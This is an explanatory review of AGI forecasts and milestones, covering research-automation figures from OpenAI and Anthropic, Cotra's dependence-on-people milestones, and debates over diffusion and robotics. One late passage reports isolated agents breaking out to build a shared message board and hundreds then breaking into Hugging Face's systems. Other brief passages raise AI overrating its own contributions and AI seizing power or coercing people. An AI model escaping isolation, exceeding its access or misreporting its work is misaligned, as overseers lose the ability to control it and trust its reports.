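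The AI Futures Project's other scenario, *AI 2040*, published in 2026, describes a plan the group recommends, not a revised forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Since August the group has stated explicitly that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a successful pause in 2027 would not show that the group had been wrong about the technology.

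### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, the company published more detailed results in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

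These results suggest a 50 percent time horizon of very roughly two to three hours on real research work, which is shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's tests almost a year earlier. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time-horizon forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. As with GDPval, the test tasks are cleaner than real ones.

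Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tests, but only a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from an AI company's work. If the horizon on METR's tests were 10 hours, it would be about 200 hours on the first kind of task and roughly three to five on the second. A forecaster would get a different date for the Automated Coder depending on which of these horizons they extrapolated.

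OpenAI's results may also misstate how much its models have improved, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate would understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those.

One of OpenAI's survey questions is close to the definition of the Automated Coder. The company asked researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. For an Automated Coder, a company would have to be willing to give up all of its software engineers. The comparison is loose, because the question concerned whole research teams and a hypothetical trade, but it suggests that OpenAI was well short of the milestone but no longer very far from it.

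People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra's initial training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are weak evidence about research taste, but they are relevant because taste separates the coding milestone from the research milestone.

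Anthropic uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement) to measure the share of its research and development that AI leads. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI did at least large parts of it under close direction.

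Anthropic based its estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that AI companies have no standard method for making such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. An AI that overrated its own contributions would raise the figure even if it did no more research.

Neither company's figure is a progress multiplier. AI could lead 26 percent of the work but barely speed up research overall if that work was easy or wasn't a bottleneck. Nor does either figure show how well AI would do the remaining work without people. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

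### The Amdahl's-law objection

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 are coding and 20 are people deciding what to try and interpreting results. AI that codes 20 times as fast cuts the 80 days to 4. The project still takes 24 days, an overall speedup of about 4.2 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 20 days, a speedup of only 5 times.

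To go 20 times as fast, the whole project would have to take 5 days, so people could do at most 5 of the original 100 days of work. A company that automated 90 percent of the work would leave people 10 days of it, so its multiplier could be at most 10, however fast its AI was.

Anthropic has already met this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

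The reply to the bottleneck objection is that the milestones include the bottleneck tasks by definition. An Automated Coder has to handle the full range of coding work, including review, well enough for a company to prefer AI alone to people alone. A superhuman AI researcher must also choose the experiments and interpret the results. An AI that sped up 80 percent of a project but couldn't do the other 20 percent wouldn't meet this milestone, so the example doesn't show that a superhuman AI researcher would be slow.

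This reply is correct, but it means the objection is a reason to expect the milestones later. The last few percent of research might take years to automate, and a trend based on the first 90 percent wouldn't reveal that. In the August update, for example, Halstead raises the possibility that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its judgement and its reliability in doing what people want, which could delay the Automated Coder.

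A milestone's definition can't as easily rule out a bottleneck in computing power, because experiments need chips however good the researchers are. Better researchers can get more from each experiment, and Lifland estimates that the research taste of the best people is about four times as valuable as that of the median researcher. But some experiments take a long time. Halstead allows for unknown delays of this kind by giving a 25 percent chance that getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI must take at least six months. Amdahl's law is therefore a stronger objection to the scenario's multipliers in the hundreds and thousands than to a multiplier of 5.

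### Where the milestones fall among the four stages

| Milestone | Nearest stage |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder or Automated Coder | Baby AGI, if it also has a wide range of other skills |
| Superhuman AI researcher | At least baby AGI, with one field at or above the level of the best people |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Anywhere from baby AGI to baby ASI, depending on its other skills |
| TED-AI | Between mature AGI and baby ASI |
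| ASI | Baby ASI or beyond |

TED-AI is near the border between mature AGI and baby ASI. The group has described it both as "at least as good as" top experts, which is a demanding form of mature AGI, and as better than them, which is baby ASI. The group's ASI greatly exceeds the best individuals but doesn't have to exceed humanity as a whole, so a date for it could be years earlier than a date for mature ASI.

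The coding milestones are the easiest to mistake for AGI, but a system that could only write code wouldn't even be a baby AGI. Code is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can test it within seconds, so an AI company can give its models millions of coding problems to practise on. A drug trial, by contrast, may take years to show whether a decision was right. An Automated Coder might write all the software for a drug programme and still fail to recognise that the company should abandon the drug.

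The case for expecting mature AGI soon after the coding milestone depends on the feedback loop, in which the automated coder would help build its more general successors. This is a prediction about how research will go, and the group is unsure how quickly it will come true. In November its members thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, but the least confident member saw a 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would not exist by the end of that year.

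## Ajeya Cotra's milestones for AI that works without people

In the AI Futures Project's scheme, a company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, similarly asks how far output would fall in a whole sector of the economy if every person in it stopped working. In every major sector so far, it would fall by 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase the harvest, but if nobody could do any farm work, they would sit idle and everyone would starve.

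In *Six milestones for AI automation*, a spring 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones that a sector could pass:

- Adequacy is the first point at which output would stay above zero without people.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output.

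AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can avoid losing to another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but they contribute nothing. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave the person out.

### The test in numbers

Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units a year in some sector. The hypothetical figures below show how the sector could pass each milestone.

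| Point reached | Output without people | Output without AI | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 50 | 97 | 50 |
| Parity | 45 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Supremacy | 102 | 10 | −2 | 90 |

At adequacy, losing the people would still be a catastrophe, because AI alone makes only 3 units. At parity, people may still be much better than AI at many important tasks, so losing them would reduce output by 55 units, but AI's work as a whole now matters slightly more than theirs. At supremacy, people cost more to feed, pay and coordinate with than their work is worth, so the same budget produces 102 units without them.

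The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines don't have to add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra thinks farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent if people had to farm like medieval peasants, and they would fall by 100 percent without people, so the two losses add up to more than 190 percent. They would add up to 100 percent only if people and machines worked separately, for example if people grew 60 tonnes of wheat in one field and machines grew 40 tonnes in another.

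The definitions imply that a sector can't reach parity before adequacy. Removing the AI can at most eliminate all output, so if removing the people reduces output by less than removing the AI would, some output must remain.

Forecasters need to specify a few more details to be sure they are using the same test. One is what "removing the AI" means. Redwood Research gives a clear baseline by rewording parity as the point at which an employer would be better off firing everyone than going back to the AI of 2020. Another is how long after the removal to measure output. If every farmer vanished, crops already in the ground would keep growing, so farming would look adequate for a few weeks. A third is whether the AI gets time to reorganise. Redwood Research allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories when it applies parity to physical industry.

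### The six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the test to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. Each sector has three milestones, for a total of six. AI production covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants.

| Milestone | Cotra's date |
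|---|---|
| Research adequacy | By about spring 2028 |
| Research parity | Early 2030 |
| Research supremacy | Within a year of research parity, so by about early 2031 |
| Production adequacy | Between research supremacy and production parity, so about 2031 or early 2032 |
| Production parity | Mid-2032 |
| Production supremacy | After mid-2032 |

The two parity dates are Cotra's medians, as Redwood Research reports them. The other four dates are rougher because they are based on her verbal description of the milestones' order and the gaps between them.

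In spring 2026, Cotra thought that AI research was close to adequacy and might have passed it. AI agents could already work for long periods, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them. Her best guess was still that if a company replaced all its researchers with agents, progress would stop within weeks. But she could imagine tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code and, over years, advancing the field a little.

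Her argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) helps explain why adequacy might be so near. A project that takes years is mostly a collection of shorter tasks that a team can share, whereas several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. If AI could reliably do two-week tasks, some agents could manage the rest by dividing up a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't know the wider plan might itself be a two-month task, but adequacy only requires it to work badly.

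She expects the step from adequacy to parity to take another couple of years, because AI would have to get much better at choosing and judging research, which she considered a weakness in March 2026. She expects the step from parity to supremacy to take less than a year, because at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. This is the feedback loop from the AI Futures Project's model, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow it in the same way. A year is probably too short unless better researchers can learn much more from each experiment.

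The AI that comes out of this process would probably learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. Cotra therefore sees the three production milestones mainly as a matter of installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports a similar forecast from an interview with her. She expects that by the early 2030s AI will beat the best experts at anything they can do remotely, and that physical automation will follow within a year or two.

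The Redwood Research post gives later medians: early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars. The forecasts differ by about a year on research and more than two years on production, though some of the second gap comes from the added military requirement.

### How a definition can double or triple a forecast

Cotra remarks that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median timeline of someone who expects it within a few years. In spring 2026, she estimated that research adequacy was about two years away, research parity a little under four, and production parity a little over six. Using the second milestone instead of the first therefore roughly doubles the wait, and using the third roughly triples it.

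The ratio is large because the wait for the first milestone is short. Someone who expected research adequacy in 40 years, with the same gaps after it, would expect production parity in about 44, so the choice of definition would change the wait by only about 10 percent. This comparison assumes that the gaps don't grow with the wait, but for some forecasters they do.

Some changes of definition matter less. In Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 predictions, AI research counts as fully automated if firing all the technical staff of the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. She says this threshold is arbitrary and somewhat beyond parity. A Redwood Research forecast uses a stricter threshold of about 5 percent, but still gives full automation a 26 percent chance by the end of 2028, compared with 30 percent for parity. If AI passes quickly from parity to near-complete automation,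 the exact threshold hardly affects the date.

Adding a new kind of work to a milestone has a bigger effect on its estimated probability. In January, Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. She gave a 5 percent chance of AI that outperforms the leading expert in every field by then, and a 2.5 percent chance of AI that could survive without people.

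The gaps between her medians are also easy to misread, because the difference between two medians is usually longer than the forecaster expects the step between them to take. Suppose each of two steps has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten, independently of the other. The median for the first step is one year, but the median for finishing both is 11 years, because there is only a 36 percent chance that both take one year. The two medians are therefore ten years apart, even though the second step will probably take one year. In a Redwood Research forecast, the medians for research parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but the median time from one to the other is only about 1.75 years, assuming parity arrives before 2035.

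### Whether anyone could tell

Adequacy is almost impossible to observe, because a company whose AI could barely do research alone would have no reason to send its researchers home and lose nearly all its progress. Cotra accepts that it will be hard to tell when AI first reaches this milestone. It may therefore never be clear whether a forecast of research adequacy in 2028 was right.

A company could run a smaller test by giving a team of agents some chips and a research goal and leaving them alone for three months. If they got stuck within weeks, as Cotra expected, that would be decent evidence against adequacy. Success would be harder to interpret, because the agents would have started with tools and ideas people had recently produced.

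Parity is also hypothetical, but people can estimate it by asking whether they would mind losing their human colleagues more than losing the AI. OpenAI's survey about trading teammates for coding agents is a rough version of this question. Supremacy should be the easiest to observe, because companies would save money by removing people, and some would presumably do so.

Cotra prefers evidence from inside AI companies. Mogensen and Stockton report that she would like to know what share of code changes AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, and how much authority companies give it over larger decisions. The share of code that AI writes, which companies like to announce, is weak evidence of whether people are still essential. She also wants more randomised trials of productivity. METR's first, in 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. A later one suggested the opposite but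 had methodological problems.

### A self-sufficient AI population

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed another milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on. It is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

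Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to keep repairing their power supply, buildings and chips. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would have to replace scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

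This is close to production adequacy but somewhat harder. Suppose an AI population runs on 100 million chips, 10 million of which fail each year, and robots could make a million replacements a year without human help. AI production would have reached adequacy, but the population would still shrink.

Cotra wrote the post after the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't think the argument was worth having because people read phrases like "most economically valuable work" in very different ways. It is much harder to read "still running after everyone has died" in a way that today's AI satisfies. The milestone is also directly relevant to the risk she works on, because a hostile AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy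 itself too. She warns against waiting for this milestone before taking precautions, since AI might seize power while it still relied on people for physical work.

Unlike most definitions of AGI, self-sufficiency depends on what people have built and installed. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them, AI might not survive without people. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, so anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about what will happen.

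Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. In a later debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, published in Asterisk magazine as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she called the ten-year date a 50 percent forecast. That date is more than three years after her mid-2032 median for production parity, so the two forecasts are consistent only if self-sufficiency comes well after parity.

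### The milestones on the four-stage scale

| Cotra's milestone | Nearest stage |
|---|---|
| Research adequacy | Baby AGI, if the AI also has a wide range of other skills |
| Research parity | Baby AGI, near its upper end |
| Research supremacy | Baby ASI within AI research, and probably at least mature AGI overall |
| Production adequacy; self-sufficient AI population | Around mature AGI, plus capable robots |
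| Production parity | Between mature AGI and baby ASI, plus many capable robots |
| Production supremacy | Between baby ASI and mature ASI |

These matches are approximate because Cotra's test measures how much a sector depends on people, not how capable its AI is. A company with ten times as many chips as another could reach research parity earlier with the same model.

Cotra thinks production supremacy would make people worse than useless for any goal with a measurable physical result, from mining ore to reshaping a planet, and that AI could then easily take over the world if it wanted to. This milestone is close to mature ASI, but people can be useless to a system that doesn't exceed all of humanity combined, because working with them may take more effort than it is worth.

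### Timothy B. Lee's objections

In their debate, Cotra's median estimate for full self-sufficiency is ten years away and Lee's is 50. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. Yet, according to Cotra, he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the physical world.

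Lee has reported on robots for years and has seen them spread slowly even when they worked. Six years before the debate, he visited the delivery company Starship and thought its robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour, would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Their hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and a prototype may cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

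Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and suspects that the main reason these robots are not very useful is that their "brains" are bad. If so, better AI would make existing bodies much more valuable. Demand would not be an obstacle either. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that billions of people do physical work, so the market for a cheap robot that could replace them would be nearly unlimited.

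The time needed to build enough robots depends heavily on how many are enough. If manufacturers built 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after more than 13, and a billion after almost 17. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her ten-year forecast. Lee is considering 100 million to a billion robots, and expects building them to take 10 to 20 years from the first really capable prototype. If production doubled every year, manufacturers would have built only about 600,000 robots by mid-2032, so Cotra's date for production parity seems to require faster growth or a lot of help from other machines.

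Lee objects that companies may never have an incentive to remove the last people. A simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as somebody brings it the parts. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 percent of each job and hire people for the rest. That would be a huge economic change, but the AI would still fail Cotra's test, because a mine that needs one person for 1 percent of the work stops when that person dies. Lee also doubts that automating the staff of a chip factory would pay, unless the factory ran much faster without them. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and staff new factories would be very profitable.

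The objection about tacit knowledge concerns unwritten skills. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge before any such disaster, because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects later AI to be good at recovering lost knowledge by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

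Her other reply is that AI might not need humanoid robots. A superintelligent system could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. He also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. This weakens the argument that AI will never work without people more than the argument that getting there will be slow.

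Lee's examples are good evidence about how fast robots spread when people do the engineering, but weaker evidence about a world where AI has already reached research supremacy. Cotra expects AI to reach that milestone before the production ones. Lee's argument about the last 1 percent would still hold in that world, at least for a while, because it depends on cost rather than on AI's capabilities.

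Cotra and Lee would both accept earlier dates for weaker milestones. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would tolerate it. He estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands could be enough. The number matters to her because an AI could more easily coerce or recruit a few thousand people than millions. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions, and she would like researchers to map the whole production chain and track how that number falls. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, because rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were keeping an essential role.

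## Forecasts that separate capability from use in the economy

Lee's doubts about a self-sufficient AI population are mostly about how long it takes to build and install things, not how capable AI will become. The ordinary economy adds a further delay, because people also have to decide whether to use AI. The diffusion gap is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing much of it. Forecasters who expect a long gap often sound sceptical about AI's capabilities, even when they expect the early stages of AGI about as soon as anyone else.

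### In the laboratory and in the field

In 2023 Steve Newman asked which of two events people mean by the arrival of AGI. One is a single AI of human-level intelligence, without a body, that barely runs on an entire data centre. The other is a factory owner being able to order a thousand affordable robot workers for Monday morning. In Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, he lists ten things that can differ between the two:

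- cost per hour of work
- availability, meaning how many copies the world's chips and robots can support
- quality, from a mediocre worker to the best in the world
- independence from human help
- speed
- training, meaning whether the AI can start work or must first learn the job
- ability to cope with real workplaces as well as tests
- reliability, safety and security
- physical bodies, and how skilled they are
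- adoption

Newman estimates how long the first item might take. In 2023, AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency about every nine months, and chips were delivering about 27 percent more computing per dollar each year. Over two years, the first trend cuts the cost of running AI by a factor of about 6.3 and the second by about 1.6, for a combined factor of about ten. At that rate, an AGI that cost $1,000 an hour, which he calls a laboratory curiosity, would take six years to reach $1 an hour. But he says a superhuman AI might be well worth $1,000 an hour, so customers might pay for a baby ASI at a price where a mature AGI would still be a laboratory curiosity.

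How much of the list matters depends on what the forecast is for. A few expert-level copies of an AI in one laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon. Speeding up AI research might take thousands or millions of copies, but no robot bodies. Transforming the whole economy would take many millions of copies, probably with robot bodies. Newman was responding to a paper that put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 below 1 percent. Its milestone was human-level robots in mass quantities at less than $25 an hour, so a reader could accept that estimate and still expect AGI in a laboratory by 2030.

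### Alexander's two-part forecast

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts capability and use separately in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The diffusion gap is the time from AGI's arrival until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. He sees a 25 percent chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50 percent chance that it is shorter than ten. All his forecasts assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research.

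The ten-year median comes from a comparison with personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. So far, AI has spread faster than they did. It could also help with its own adoption, for instance by doing the work of an IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation accounts for nearly all the probability Alexander puts on a gap longer than ten years.

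One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten multiplied the two 25 percent figures and got a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6 percent, that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. Another reader reached the same figure but wasn't sure that the odds multiply that way.

The product covers only one path to 2030, in which AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and spreads in less than three years. AGI could also arrive in mid-2028 and spread in two years, or arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half. If Alexander's probabilities are distributed evenly between the dates he gives, these other paths add about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 8 percent.

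Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the length of the gap is independent of the date of AGI, which seems unlikely. If AGI came by 2027 because AI had learned to speed up its own development, it might soon be very good at organising its own adoption too. If this raised the chance of a short gap after an early AGI from 25 to 50 percent, the path would have a probability of 12.5 percent. But an early AGI might instead arrive before companies had the chips to run it widely or regulators had rules for it. If that cut the chance of a short gap to 10 percent, the path's probability would be 2.5 percent.

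Other commenters wanted to bet on the forecast but couldn't agree on what it predicted. One argued that a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 should make Alexander willing to bet on a collapse in knowledge-work employment by the end of that year. This confuses AI being able to do jobs with AI actually doing them, which the diffusion gap is meant to keep separate. A better objection was that the end of the gap is also ambiguous. One commenter leads a software team whose senior engineers no longer write code by hand, but they still have their jobs and spend about a third of their time reviewing code. Whether AI is "doing" those jobs depends on whether it has to replace the worker.

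Alexander also forecasts a "superhuman gap" between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. The later milestone is close to baby ASI, although he allows a different AI for each field. His median for this gap is four years, which is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading in most of the futures he considers. Someone who dated the stages by office employment could then be a whole stage behind.

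His most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031. By the late 2030s, more than half of jobs would be automated, and an AI would exist that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year if given laboratories and factories. These dates are earlier than his medians, as most likely dates often are.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, and they think the date of AGI matters very little. Their essay in AI Snake Oil contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects on the world were immediate. They think AGI's arrival will not be obvious and its effects will not be immediate.

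They argue that AI's effects depend on adoption, which moves only as fast as institutions change. Companies have to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. Narayanan's July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), gives the example of electric factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came from moving power to wherever it was useful and rebuilding the factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years.

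The history of technologies such as electricity is good evidence that reorganisation is slow when people do all of it. It is weaker evidence about AGI, which could do some of the work itself, such as redesigning a factory, but couldn't make hospital staff trust it or legislators vote faster.

Narayanan also has evidence that today's AI is harder to use than its test scores suggest. His team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The benchmarks his team examined give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks and an agent that fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it succeeds at, but the second is nearly useless for automation.

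Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They think people can keep even a very capable AI as a tool by limiting what it may do without oversight, and therefore that no level of capability makes losing control inevitable.

The distinction is useful, but an AI can sometimes take power that nobody gave it. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a storage area they could all reach and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably point out that better isolation might have prevented this, but isolation has to improve as agents become more capable.

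They also argue that people can recognise AGI only in hindsight. Under a definition such as the OpenAI charter's, whether an AI counts as AGI depends on how it performs in real jobs, which no laboratory can fully reproduce. Their extreme example is a medical researcher. Society won't let an AI run large experiments on people on its own authority, so it can't do the whole job however capable it is. This is a serious problem for definitions based on economic impact, but less so for the four stages, because an evaluator can ask how good the AI's decisions would be if it had a person's permissions. The answer would still be uncertain, but probably wouldn't stay uncertain for decades.

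### When an AI company is its own customer

The case for slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which could use automated researchers immediately. They could then develop a much more capable AI within months, while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous one.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered this in 2025 by listing bottlenecks that would remain, including computing costs, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of working on the same popular ideas. They accepted that they could be wrong, and that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow, so they wanted early warning systems for self-improvement. They pointed out that a date for AGI wouldn't provide this warning, because AI might meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse.

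In the 2026 AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan separates self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of them implies any of the others. "Self-improvement" could mean an AI that tests thousands of small adjustments to its own design and keeps the ones that work, a process researchers have automated for years. It could also mean replacing all the world's AI researchers. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for real-world tests, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials that developing a medical treatment can take.

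The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias after METR's report on Anthropic. He doesn't accept the reported acceleration at face value, and even if he did, he would doubt that large gains mostly in mathematics and coding would soon transform society. He argues that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics wouldn't get rich, because there is little demand for mathematical consulting and the skill doesn't carry over enough to other professions. He makes an exception for security, where an AI far better than the others at the military and security side of coding could upset the balance of power.

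These answers are good arguments against the idea that an announcement from a laboratory would soon put everyone out of work, but weaker ones against the claim that automated research would matter at all. The history of electric factories doesn't help to answer whether the feedback loop in the AI Futures Model would produce more general AI, because that is a question about research. Narayanan limits his framework to the period before any such discontinuity.

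### When AI agents learn to work together

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a DeepMind Institute essay on economic thresholds, offers another explanation of why capable AI has changed the economy so little. It argues that tests of single agents measure the wrong thing, because the competitors in a market are organisations. On this view, the economy would change drastically when AI agents could coordinate well, not merely when each became skilled.

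Their technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), illustrates this with an economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are very good at helping others work together. A firm needs both skills, so the model combines its average scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A coder alone gets 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and gets 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so they can't compensate for each other's.

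Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. Each member has a coordination score, and if the firm's average is *c*, output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1 workers. The coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm has six people. At 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. Human organisations stay below 1 because attention is limited, information gets lost when work changes hands, and people have their own careers to pursue. Copies of an AI could in principle share their complete working memory and a single goal.

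Adding AI to this economy gives four regimes. The large market in the table can absorb any amount of output at a fixed price, while the small one becomes saturated as output grows.

| Regime | Individual skill | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person working alone, but not above the best person at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | Everyone keeps working; pay falls 30 percent for coders and writers and 46 percent for coordinators |
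| Supercompetent AI | Above every person at every task | No higher than 1 | AI firms stay at about seven copies; pay falls much further, and coordinators now earn more than coders and writers |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes over the large market; some coordinators lose their jobs |
| ASI | Above every person at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes over the large market; coordinators lose their jobs, but coders and writers still work in the small one |

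Wages fall at minimal AGI even though human teams are still better than AI, because a company can run as many copies as it likes for the cost of the computing, and the extra output lowers the price of what people produce. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. If so, stable employment would be weak evidence that AI is having no effect. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports some early signs of this. In the occupations most exposed to AI, studies found that employment of young people had fallen by 7.7 to 19 percent and starting pay by 4.2 percent, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. These are correlations, and other causes could explain them.

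Job losses can be gradual or sudden in the model. When AI's individual skills improve inside a firm that employs both people and AI, the firm gradually replaces its coders and writers. When AI's coordination improves instead, all-AI firms can suddenly undercut all-human firms. In one example, all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. That score is well below 1, so employment could change suddenly before AI becomes supercooperative.

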